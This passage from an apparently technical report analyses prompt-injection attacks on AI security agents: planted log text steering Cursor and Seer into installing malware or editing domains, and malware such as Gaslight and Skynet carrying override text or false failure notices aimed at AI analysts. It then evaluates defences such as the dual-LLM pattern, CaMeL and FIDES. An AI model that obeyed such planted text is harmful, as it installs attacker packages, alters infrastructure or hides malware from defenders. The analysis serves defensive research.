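The August version of the Sentry attack added a second AI agent, Seer, which Sentry uses to analyse errors. When Cursor asks Sentry's connector about an error, Seer reads the planted report and returns an analysis that presents the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor accepts the finding and runs the malicious package. Tenet described the same route from Seer to OpenAI's Codex.

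The text starts as a report from an anonymous holder of a public key and becomes an analysis from Sentry after passing through Seer. A source label naming the last system to handle the text would correctly read "Sentry" but make the claim look more reliable than it is. An engineer who sees both agents recommend the same package might also count the recommendations as two opinions, although both depend on one stranger's report.

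Defences that work on fields come too late on the customer's side, because Seer has already mixed the sender's text into a paragraph. AIOpsShield, for example, would have to replace that text with a placeholder inside Sentry, before Seer reads the report. Shah and Kathrotia's proposal for labels that survive every summary would also be harder to carry out, because two companies would have to use the same labels and pass them on.

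The package name in the planted text does have to survive the rewriting, or the second agent will install the wrong package. Code on the customer's side could search the original report for that name and hold back any package that only a stranger had mentioned.

### Warning the agent about its tools

Tenet instructed agents in the system prompt to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Sternberg told TechSpective that the agent regards the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data. This fits the AIOpsDoom results, where false diagnoses worked far better than commands. Sternberg's explanation is still a guess about what happens inside the model, and the published accounts don't compare success rates with and without the warning.

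Shah's two sentences telling the agent only to report did much better on most models, probably because they forbid an action, while Tenet's warning relies on the model judging a text. A ban on running fixes applies even when the model is convinced that the fix is right. But developers who want the agent to repair something can't use the ban.

### MCP compared with direct function calling

In function calling, the older way to give a model tools, the developer builds the tool definitions and the code that runs them into the agent. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared function calling with MCP across 3,250 attack scenarios. The tests used seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, on finance and healthcare tasks, with default settings and no added defences. Another model judged the outcomes, and human experts who checked 300 of them mostly agreed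 with its judgments.

| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for example through prompt injection | 59% | 68.28% |
| The surrounding software, for example through altered tool parameters | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

MCP does better overall, but the bottom row is almost exactly the average of the two above it, so the ranking depends on weighting both kinds of attack equally. An attacker who can only write into a log cannot alter a tool call in transit or register a new tool. The first row is closer to that attacker's position, and MCP does worse there. Gasmi and colleagues attribute this to MCP passing more context to the model.

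Even the first row is a poor guide to Ghostjacking because it includes attacks on the system prompt and the user's own message. Gasmi and colleagues report that both designs were vulnerable to text planted in tool output, the route Tenet used, but do not rank them. The cloud provider also mattered nearly as much as the design. With function calling, 55.42% of attacks on the model succeeded on Microsoft's Azure and 63% on Amazon's AWS.

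Some of the paper's other numbers conflict. For simple attacks, which use one technique against one target, one section gives 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP. A later section gives 45.3% and 38.7%, making function calling the higher of the two.

The headline result, that chained attacks succeed 91 to 96% of the time, has a more basic problem. Gasmi and colleagues define a chain as a series of steps in which each step runs only if the one before it succeeded. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then a product:

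P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step k, given the steps before it)

No factor can be greater than 1, so adding a step can't raise the product. But on Azure, the measured success rate for function calling rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. Counting a chain as a success whenever any of its steps worked would produce a similar rise, since five independent attempts at 35% give 88%. Alternatively, the longer chains may have contained better attacks. The study doesn't show whether a SOC should prefer MCP or function calling for an agent that reads logs.

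Newer benchmarks test MCP in more detail. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) runs 12 types of attack with 709 tools that the agent actually executes, and *COPEX* (2026) covers 25 types in 125 scenarios, including attacks that redirect the network connection to a different server. Many such attacks depend on tampering with a tool or a connection. In Tenet's three cases, the connectors worked as designed, so checking them for tampering would not have revealed the problem.

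### Read and write access in one agent

Tenet argues that its three cases are one problem: an agent reads outside data that it trusts, and the same agent can act on it. Bilal and colleagues have a notation that makes this precise. They describe each level of autonomy by the tools an agent can read with, the tools it can write with, and the gates, meaning checks that it cannot bypass:

A = (T_read, T_write, G)

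In the Cloudflare demonstration, T_read contained the query for firewall events, T_write contained a tool for changing Cloudflare's settings, and G was apparently empty. Each connector is reasonable on its own, but together they let strangers propose changes to a team's domain. A team that installs them months apart might do so without ever deciding to allow this.

Bilal and colleagues also distinguish permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. An agent that could only propose changes would have shown the analyst a new address for the domain, and someone who runs that domain has a fair chance of noticing that the address isn't theirs. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends limiting agents that read logs to read-only access and giving each its own identity with as few permissions as possible. A separate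 identity would let investigators tell the agent's changes from the analyst's, but it would not stop a bad edit that the agent's permissions allow.

Tenet released agent-jackstop, a free set of hardened configurations for Cursor and Claude Code. They deny outbound network access by default, require a person to approve each command, and keep the agent's commands from reading stored credentials. The network rule would stop the Datadog and Sentry attacks when the agent tried to download the package. It probably wouldn't stop the Cloudflare attack, because the agent only has to contact Cloudflare, which it must also do for its ordinary work. Against that attack, the defender has to rely on human approval or remove the second connector. Agent-jackstop also instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted, but the same kind of instruction failed in Tenet's tests.

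Tenet reported the attacks to all three services in June. Coverage in SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine includes no reply from Cloudflare or Datadog, but Tenet says the platforms acknowledge they cannot fix the problem on their side. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw in its Claude Desktop app before the talk. A poisoned document supplied an access token from the attacker's own environment, and the app's network gateway accepted it, which let data out of the sandbox. Anthropic could fix this as an ordinary software bug because the gateway should never have accepted the token.

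For the other three attacks, Sternberg sees no agreement on who is responsible for what, and compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing. He points out that Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with Sentry's data, and that Anthropic doesn't know which package installations are normal at a given company. But Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare know which fields outsiders can write and could label them in the data their connectors return. Their customers can decide whether an agent that reads those fields may also install packages or edit a domain.

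## Malware written to disrupt the AI that analyses it

Labelling the fields that outsiders can write only helps if a record also has fields they can't write. A malware sample has no such fields, because the attacker chose the code, the text inside it, its function names and the company name in its header. An analyst still has to read this content to learn what the file does, and so does a model doing the same job.

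The model usually works from the output of tools such as Ghidra, which turns machine code back into something like source code, or from a list of the readable text in the file, rather than from the raw bytes. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which a model runs such tools through MCP, sometimes with permission to run shell commands as well. These tools reproduce text that an attacker wrote, as the online shop's firewall did, but the firewall also added a rule identifier of its own.

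### What SentinelLABS found in Gaslight

macOS.Gaslight is a backdoor and data stealer for Apple computers. It can give its operator a command line on the victim's machine, and it carries a script that copies browser data and the file of saved passwords. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes an unusual addition: 3.5 kilobytes of text containing 38 false "system" messages, a little over 90 characters each on average. Some report expired tokens, full disks or processes killed for lack of memory. Others warn of injection vulnerabilities. The formatting around them imitates the markers that an AI triage program might use to fence off data in its own prompt.

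SentinelLABS infers that the messages are meant to make an AI analyst abort, shorten or refuse its work. This is a reasonable inference because a human analyst would have no use for prompt markers. It is unknown whether the messages work. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reports no test of the text on any model. *Предназначенная для macOS малварь Gaslight обманывает ИИ-инструменты* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, claims in its headline that Gaslight deceives AI tools, but its text says the analysts found no evidence that such injections fool real products. SentinelLABS's report does not contain that statement, and a lack of evidence means little if nobody ran a test.

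SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Its stated evidence is Apple's classification of the file. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, detects Gaslight under a rule from a family called BONZAI, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korea. XProtect also detects a sibling sample under a rule from a second family, AIRPIPE, which SentinelLABS links to the same country. But the rule for Gaslight matches only the file's hash, a fingerprint of its exact bytes, so the match doesn't show which code Gaslight shares with earlier malware, only how Apple classified it. Apple may have had good grounds, but SentinelLABS doesn't explain why it ties either family to North Korea. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* (2026) states without qualification that North Korean hackers developed the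 malware.

### An earlier attempt that failed

Check Point Research had described a cruder attempt a year earlier. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The program's author, who apparently named it Skynet, had planted one text in it that instructed the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware.

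The attempt failed when Check Point Research had OpenAI's o3 examine the code through a reverse-engineering tool. The model carried on with its original task, and an identical test on GPT-4.1 gave a similar result. These are single demonstrations on two models, but Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) got the same result on a larger set in *ALIBI*. They planted explicit override text in 35 malicious Windows programs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not call any of them benign.

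Skynet also looked unfinished. It set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research could only speculate about why the author included the text. Gaslight is a working backdoor and its text is more elaborate, but only Skynet has a published test result, so Gaslight's better craftsmanship doesn't show that its attack succeeds.

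### False failure notices

A model that analyses files runs inside a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model, runs its tools and returns their output. Real runs go wrong, so many harnesses also put notices about timeouts, errors or remaining budget into the prompt. With Gaslight's text in the file, a request for its readable strings might add this to the prompt:

```
harness:  tool "list strings" started
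sample:   (text that imitates an out-of-memory error)
sample:   (text that imitates an expired-token notice)
harness:  tool "list strings" finished
```

The labels on the left are for the reader. A simple agent's prompt would either omit them or include them as text that an attacker could imitate in a sample.

A model can't safely ignore all such notices. If the decompiler really did run out of memory, its output is incomplete, and a careful agent should retry or stop. The attack exploits this caution. Gaslight's messages give the model a reason not to reach a verdict, unlike the imitated log structure in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, which supplied a finished verdict.

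An agent that checked the notices would find some of them doubtful. For example, if the token for the model's own service had expired, the model would not be running to read the notice. A token for some other tool might have expired, though.

Coding agents already mix these sources. According to Pillar Security, a vendor paraphrasing Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code wraps the context it adds in a system reminder, and text that imitates a system command can trigger the model's injection defences. The model may then show the text to the operator instead of acting on it. This is a good outcome if an operator is watching, but in an unattended scanner, stopping to report an injection still interrupts the analysis.

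SentinelLABS contrasts Gaslight's 38 messages with earlier samples that relied on a single block. A long run of failures might be more convincing than one, but it also gives a human or a simple pattern match more to detect. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches.

### No verdict instead of a false one

Skynet's author wanted a clean verdict, whereas Gaslight's messages seem intended to cause denial of analysis, in which the model never delivers a verdict. The clearest evidence that this can work comes from *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), a post for the software security company JFrog that examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. Instead of messages like Gaslight's, the file opened with text about classified weapons documents, which was meant to set off the guardrail, a safety layer around the model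 that cuts off the response when the input or output looks forbidden.

Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup he tried, including the chatbot and Claude Code. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the hidden code. In some blocked cases, the model had started describing the suspicious code before the guardrail deleted the partial response. Cohen doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs, and he expects the results to change as vendors adjust their guardrails. His test also doesn't show how models would respond to Gaslight, because a false memory error contains nothing forbidden.

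A false "benign" verdict takes more work from the attacker. The programs that Choi and colleagues modified succeeded when the planted text was a cover story instead of a command. It presented the malware as a self-test component of a security product, which would explain why the program recorded the screen and watched the clipboard. The code itself didn't change, and the suspicious functions stayed visible. These are the verdicts on the 35 programs that Gemini had called malicious before the change:

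| Model | Called benign | Called anything other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The last column probably overstates the effect on GPT and Claude. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them only suspicious from the start.

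The story also had to fit the malware. In an earlier comparison on Gemini, claiming that the program was a security product turned 83% of verdicts benign, while a vague claim that it was an academic sample turned 40%. The product story worked less well on Linux malware, much of which resembled botnet software for small networked devices. Text that triggers a refusal doesn't have to match what the malware does.

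Ordinary code can usually detect a refusal because the verdict is missing, whereas a false benign verdict looks like a correct one. Denial of analysis therefore succeeds only if the surrounding system treats a missing verdict as harmless, or if nobody investigates it. Choi and colleagues assume something like this when they rank "unknown" closer to "benign" than to "suspicious" in their scoring, reasoning that an abstention prompts no immediate action from an analyst.

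A shortened analysis is harder to catch than a refusal, because a report with a verdict may look complete even if the agent skipped half its checks.

### Moving decisions out of the prompt

The harness can detect failures without relying on the model. The service returns an error code when a token expires, and the operating system reports when a process is killed. The harness can then renew the token, restart the tool or end the run. With this design, a false notice in the sample can't end the run, though it could still lead the model to write less. If the harness also passes real failures to the model as ordinary text, some of the original confusion between real and false notices returns. This design remains a proposal. SentinelLABS advises developers to treat a sample's contents as hostile input and never as instructions, but it doesn't test a harness built this way.

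Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, tested related measures on small synthetic programs that contained no live malware. Two models proposed an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases when the planted text was mixed into the prompt. Presenting everything from the program as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, reduced this to 15 of 40. Code outside the model then refused all 15 unsafe actions and approved all 40 matching requests from the analyst. In a later test with real analysis tools, the planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action, so the evidence for the refusals comes only from the first experiment.

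Those refusals wouldn't help against Gaslight, which appears designed to make the agent give up. An action gate can block commands, but an agent that gives up proposes none. The harness would instead have to require the agent to complete its analysis, for example by rejecting any report until every check on a required list has run. Santos-Grueiro didn't test this approach.

He did test a way to stop repetition from counting as proof. When three tools extract the same planted string, a model may cite three findings in support of one false claim. His system kept a table outside the model that recorded where each finding came from, and the model could cite entries but not write them. A check that ignored common origins accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. A second check, which counted findings with a common origin as one finding, accepted it in none and still accepted all 32 well-supported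 claims. This second check can only group findings whose connection the tools have recorded.

Another option is to give the model fixed features instead of text, such as whether the file has a valid signature, which system functions it uses and how random its bytes look. The signature is especially useful because a certificate from outside the file confirms it. Gaslight installs itself under a label that imitates an Apple service, but it has only an ad hoc signature, which identifies no developer. Choi and colleagues propose checking signatures and comparing a file with known products, but they tested only a prompt that told Gemini to distrust the file's claims about itself. With that prompt, benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 of 35.

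Fixed features leave out evidence, as AIOpsShield's placeholders do. SentinelLABS found the operator's commands and 15 configuration names in Gaslight's readable strings. Some of those names refer to Linux and GitHub features that the sample doesn't use, which suggested a larger toolset. A model given only fixed features would miss the commands, the names and the 38 false messages, which are a strong sign of malice.

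Filtering out only the planted text discards less material but is also less reliable. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) tested this on 20 programs. According to Santos-Grueiro's summary, detection caught all 20 attacks in plain lists of strings but only 15 of 24 planted functions in decompiled code. Attacks adapted to the classifier got past it in 13 of 20 cases.

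Conventional scanners can run alongside the model, and planted English can't persuade them. Cohen reports that the signals that exposed the Shai-Hulud sample could be found without AI, among them an installation script in a package that should have contained only type definitions. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* notes that pattern rules and behavioural checks still work on a similar file. But these methods don't catch everything. A month after someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, none of the static engines there detected it. Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of 39 programs after Choi and colleagues added their cover story, probably because the extra data disturbed the features it matches.

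The simplest rule is that an aborted analysis never counts as a pass. Cohen recommends sending files whose analysis aborts to static analysis, a sandbox or a person, and treating an injection attempt as evidence against the file, but he reports no trial of this approach. A SOC that adopted the rule would have to find out how many harmless files also cause refusals or crashes, since each would need further analysis. An attacker could add to that workload by submitting harmless files full of text that triggers refusals.

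The rule also needs a verdict field that code can check, separate from the model's prose. In Santos-Grueiro's test with three tools, the models' free-text answers repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, even though the stricter check had rejected it. He fixed this by having ordinary code write the final report using only the checked claims.

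## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In Santos-Grueiro's first experiment, the same model read the planted text and proposed actions, and code then had to refuse the unsafe ones. Another approach uses separate models for reading and acting, so the model that chooses the actions never sees the planted text. This can keep an agent from editing a domain or installing a package on an attacker's instructions, but an attacker who only wants an alert closed as harmless may still succeed.

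### Two models and a controller

The idea dates from April 2023, when *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divided an email assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes requests from the user and has tools. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between the two models and carries out the actions.

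Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display $VAR2 to the user. A command hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools.

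Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only has to sort text into fixed categories. Code can check that the model's answer is exactly one of those categories and then pass it on.

He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is harder to build, less pleasant to use, and fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The displayed text can still fool whoever reads it, which in a SOC is the analyst, so the design does nothing about the distorted summaries that Pandey and Bhujang measured.

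### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put the principle more generally. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to achieve this:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
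|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | The content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for its own document |
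| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | The quarantined model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Whatever it can reach through data retrieved later |

In one example of plan-then-execute, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient or a second email, but it can change the message the boss receives.

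None of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues covers a SOC. The closest is a résumé-screening assistant, because applicants write the text it has to judge. They apply the map-reduce and dual LLM patterns to this case. Map-reduce keeps text planted by one applicant from affecting the assessment of the others, but it can't stop applicants from lying about their experience.

### CaMeL

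Even when the models are split, an attacker can tamper with the data that the privileged model's plan relies on. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies this gap, and Willison (2025) explains it with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

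Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), has the privileged model turn the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those tags against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds checks that run before the program does, describes these policies as ordinary Python functions. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so a policy for sending email can block the email or ask the user.

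Under this design, planted text can't add a tool call to the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a formal model of dual-LLM agents, but finds that tags following only the data aren't enough for every program. A program may branch on an untrusted value, and the action inside the branch might then depend on what the attacker wrote even if it contains only trusted values. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this by also tagging whatever depends on the branch, but the formal model doesn't cover that mode.

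Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If users are asked to approve the actions that a policy blocks, those who see many requests start to approve everything.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data in a similar way but lets the planner choose each step as it goes, instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label ("trusted" or "untrusted") and a confidentiality label ("public" or "secret"). Anything computed from several pieces takes their most restrictive label of each kind, as in the rule for summaries that Shah and Kathrotia discuss.

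Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, can go ahead only if both the decision to call the tool and the values passed to it are trusted. A second policy permits information to be sent only to recipients who are allowed to read it. Developers can combine or relax these policies, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

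If part of a tool's result is less trustworthy than the planner's prompt, FIDES hides that part in a variable and leaves the trusted fields visible. The planner can send the variable to a quarantined model or read the text itself. Reading it makes the planner's whole prompt untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on.

The type of the quarantined model's answer also matters. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry:

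yes-or-no answer ⊑ value from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain a planted command. A policy can therefore allow actions based on a yes-or-no answer extracted from untrusted text but refuse actions based on free text from the same source.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work that includes planted instructions, an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of these instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. Adding the same checks to the first agent also reduced its count to zero, so the checks provide the security, and the hidden variables are there to let the agent keep working.

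That zero depends on several choices. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the test couldn't reveal a field that a defender had forgotten to label. AIOpsShield had the same advantage. Costa and colleagues also corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand, which removed three apparent successes against FIDES. They excluded some kinds of attack from the corrected counts, including those that altered text without changing the agent's actions. This is reasonable for an office assistant, but in a SOC the altered text may be the verdict. Finally, they left restricted answer types out of the tested version because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

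The labels can also mark data as trusted when an attacker could control it. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious by its size, without opening the untrusted subject lines, and changed the password. This violated no policy because the amount was labelled as trusted. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an attacker could use it to trigger the password change.

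### What the protection costs

The checks also block legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that the GPT-4o agents completed with no attack under way, as Costa and colleagues measured them:

| Setting | Unprotected agent | Same agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
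| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, but it still completes 16 to 46 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which fits their results with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, better than this table. With o1 and the checks off, FIDES came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent. Descriptions of CaMeL's loss also vary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls it comparatively modest, while *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites FIDES and CaMeL for losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo.

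Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, object to this comparison because the unprotected agent in such tests acts freely, while many real agents ask a person before every consequential action. An agent with labels only has to ask when an action fails a policy check. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals in a run through AgentDojo, and FIDES needed about 19. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

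This is a fair argument for labels, but how well it applies to a SOC depends on the task. On a second benchmark, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without requiring any approvals. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading what strangers had written. A triage agent can't avoid reading untrusted text, because the right decision depends on what is in the log.

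The extra computing depends on how often the planner runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL, which plans once, used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planner the full history at every step. An agent that reads one alert takes far fewer steps, so the gap in a SOC would probably be smaller.

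Foerster and colleagues also report that their CaMeL agent retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when it had five attempts at each task and needed only one success. It completed 28% of the same tasks on the first attempt. They found that results depended mainly on the planner's quality, so newer models should reduce these losses.

### Splitting the shop's alert

A split design could handle the online shop's alert in four steps:

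1. Code sorts the fields using a table that the defender wrote in advance. The planner receives the rule identifier, description, severity and action. It also receives the count and the source address, after code has checked that they really are a number and an address. The path, query string and User-Agent go into variables.
2. The planner chooses a prepared procedure for this rule. It might look up the target server in the asset register, search for other alerts from the same address and have the quarantined model read the free text.
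3. The quarantined model reads the User-Agent and returns one value from a fixed list: "names a browser", "names a scanner", "contains attack code", "addresses the reader" or "unclear". Code replaces any other output with "unclear".
4. Code combines this value with the trusted fields and decides what happens to the alert.

```
Planner:            rule sqli-0417, severity high, 37 blocked, text hidden in $UA
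Quarantined model:  reads $UA, returns "addresses the reader"
Code:               severity high + "addresses the reader" = send to an analyst
```

The values in the list should describe the text without endorsing its claims. The list can include "names a scanner", because the quarantined model can establish that from the User-Agent, but it should not include "approved scan". Anyone can put a scanner's name in a User-Agent, and only the defender's own records can show whether somebody approved the scan.

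This design would have stopped the attack that Tenet demonstrated through Cloudflare. The planner would never have read the false scanner report in the User-Agent. Even if the quarantined model had treated the report as true, it could have returned only one value from a list of five. That value carries about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), far too little to specify a new address for the domain.

### Control-flow integrity and verdict integrity

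However, a single yes-or-no answer is enough to close an alert. Suppose the code in step 4 closes any alert whose User-Agent "names a browser". The stranger can copy a browser's name from any website and attack the shop through the query string as before. The code will then close the alert, even though no model has misread anything and the system has run only the tools its designers intended.

The split protects control-flow integrity, so untrusted text cannot determine which tools run. Untrusted text can still change the conclusion, so the split does not protect verdict integrity. If the agent closes or escalates an alert based on that conclusion, an attacker has some influence over what happens next, but only among the options the defender wrote.

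Foerster and colleagues call the corresponding attack on computer-use agents Branch Steering. Their planner writes a complete plan before it sees the screen, with branches that include routine steps such as dismissing a cookie notice. When they placed a false cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent followed its plan and clicked through to the attacker's site. They tried two defences. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure caught the false notice in only some advertisements. Asking a second model for its opinion did not reliably separate false notices from real ones without rejecting too much legitimate content. A version of the attack that altered an advertisement's pixels got past both defences.

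Their agents ran without CaMeL's or FIDES's policies, because a mouse click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Closing an alert does, so a SOC could use the labels that CaMeL and FIDES already track to forbid it whenever the decision depends on untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through an example in which a CaMeL-style agent sends an email. An injected prompt can't change the subject or body, but the recipient stays labelled untrusted because a quarantined model extracted it from someone else's text. A verdict drawn from a User-Agent would also be labelled untrusted.

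The difficulty is that a SOC wants the text to affect the verdict. Let T stand for the trusted fields, U for the untrusted text and f for whatever procedure turns them into a verdict:

verdict = f(T, U)

Full verdict integrity requires that changing the text never changes the verdict:

f(T, U₁) = f(T, U₂) for every T, U₁ and U₂

But then the verdict depends only on T, and the procedure could be replaced by a simpler one, g(T), that never receives the text. Suppose the same rule raises two alerts, one for working database commands and the other for a customer's search for a book about databases. If their trusted fields give no reason to treat them differently, g returns the same verdict for both and must be wrong about one of them.

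A better model wouldn't help, because the evidence that distinguishes the two alerts is in the part that g ignores. Full verdict integrity has a drawback unless the trusted fields are enough to decide the verdict, as when the requests came from a scanner in the defender's own asset register.

### Letting the text raise severity but never lower it

A compromise is to let the text count in one direction. Suppose severity runs from 0 (close) through 1 (queue for an analyst) to 2 (urgent). Code computes one severity from the trusted fields, g(T), and another from the quarantined model's answer, h(U), and keeps the higher:

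f(T, U) = max(g(T), h(U))

The result can't fall below g(T), whatever the text contains. If the shop's rule and its 37 blocked requests make the alert urgent, a claim about an approved security test can't make it less urgent. Attack code in the query string can still bring the alert to an analyst when the trusted fields alone would have closed it.

To illustrate the drawback, suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day, of which 50 are real attacks. The trusted fields alone would justify closing 410 alerts, including ten of the attacks. If no attacker interferes with it, the quarantined model flags eight of those ten attacks, but also 20 of the 400 harmless alerts. If it is also allowed to lower severity, it clears 495 of the 550 other harmless alerts and none of the 40 other attacks.

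| Rule | Alerts left for analysts | Attacks closed, no planted text | Attacks closed if all planted text works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the text | 590 | 10 | 10 |
| Text can only raise severity | 618 | 2 | 10 |
| Text can raise or lower severity | 123 | 2 | 50 |

The one-way rule adds 28 alerts to the queue compared with ignoring the text, and 20 of those are false alarms. The larger burden is the 495 harmless alerts that a person must now review because the model is not allowed to clear them. Many SOCs buy an agent to avoid that work, so some will accept the risk instead.

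In return, planted text can't make the system miss more attacks than it would if it ignored the text. Planted text can still cancel the benefit of reading, though. If an alert would be closed based on its trusted fields alone, the attacker only has to keep the quarantined model from flagging it, which is why the middle row rises from two to ten. The rule therefore gives little protection when the trusted fields contain almost no useful information, as with a phishing email from an unfamiliar sender.

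The rule also lets an attacker flood the queue. Suppose the analysts can read 700 alerts a day, and someone sends 2,000 requests containing obvious attack code, each triggering an alert that the SOC would have closed using the trusted fields. The queue grows from 618 alerts to 2,618. If the analysts take alerts in random order, any particular alert, including the one that matters, has about a 27% chance of being read that day. Attackers could always trigger alerts in bulk, but previously the SOC could close many of them together.

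It would help if code combined alerts that share a rule and a target, so that 2,000 raised alerts become one entry, although a real attack on the same target could then end up inside that entry. Code could also sort the raised alerts by g(T), putting those with the strongest trusted evidence first. In either case, a raised severity should only send the alert to a person. If it also triggered an automatic block, attackers could use it to cause false containment.

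Analysts still need a way to lower severity themselves. One model is endorsement in PRUDENTIA, where the user approves a piece of untrusted data once and the system treats it as trusted from then on. If an email lists ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Endorsing a User-Agent would be risky, because text written by a stranger would then count as trusted in every later step. The analyst could more safely approve only the conclusion that the alert is harmless.

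Nobody seems to have published a test of this rule on real alerts. Canale's pipeline used a looser version. Code decided which alerts Gemini 4 could close, but the model could still use the text when deciding whether to close them.

### A decoy that collects hostile text

McKerchar, writing after April 2026, found that none of the mainstream agent harnesses, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. Organisations that want this separation therefore have to build it themselves.

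In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) recognise the problem, but their research system does not yet solve it. They set up a decoy storage bucket in Amazon's cloud that no legitimate user has reason to open. When someone opens it, a language model investigates through MCP tools and writes an incident report. They assume that the attacker writes part of the telemetry, because Amazon records the names of requested files and the User-Agent as sent. A decoy that accepts uploads makes this worse, since an intruder can then give files any name and expect a defender to read it.

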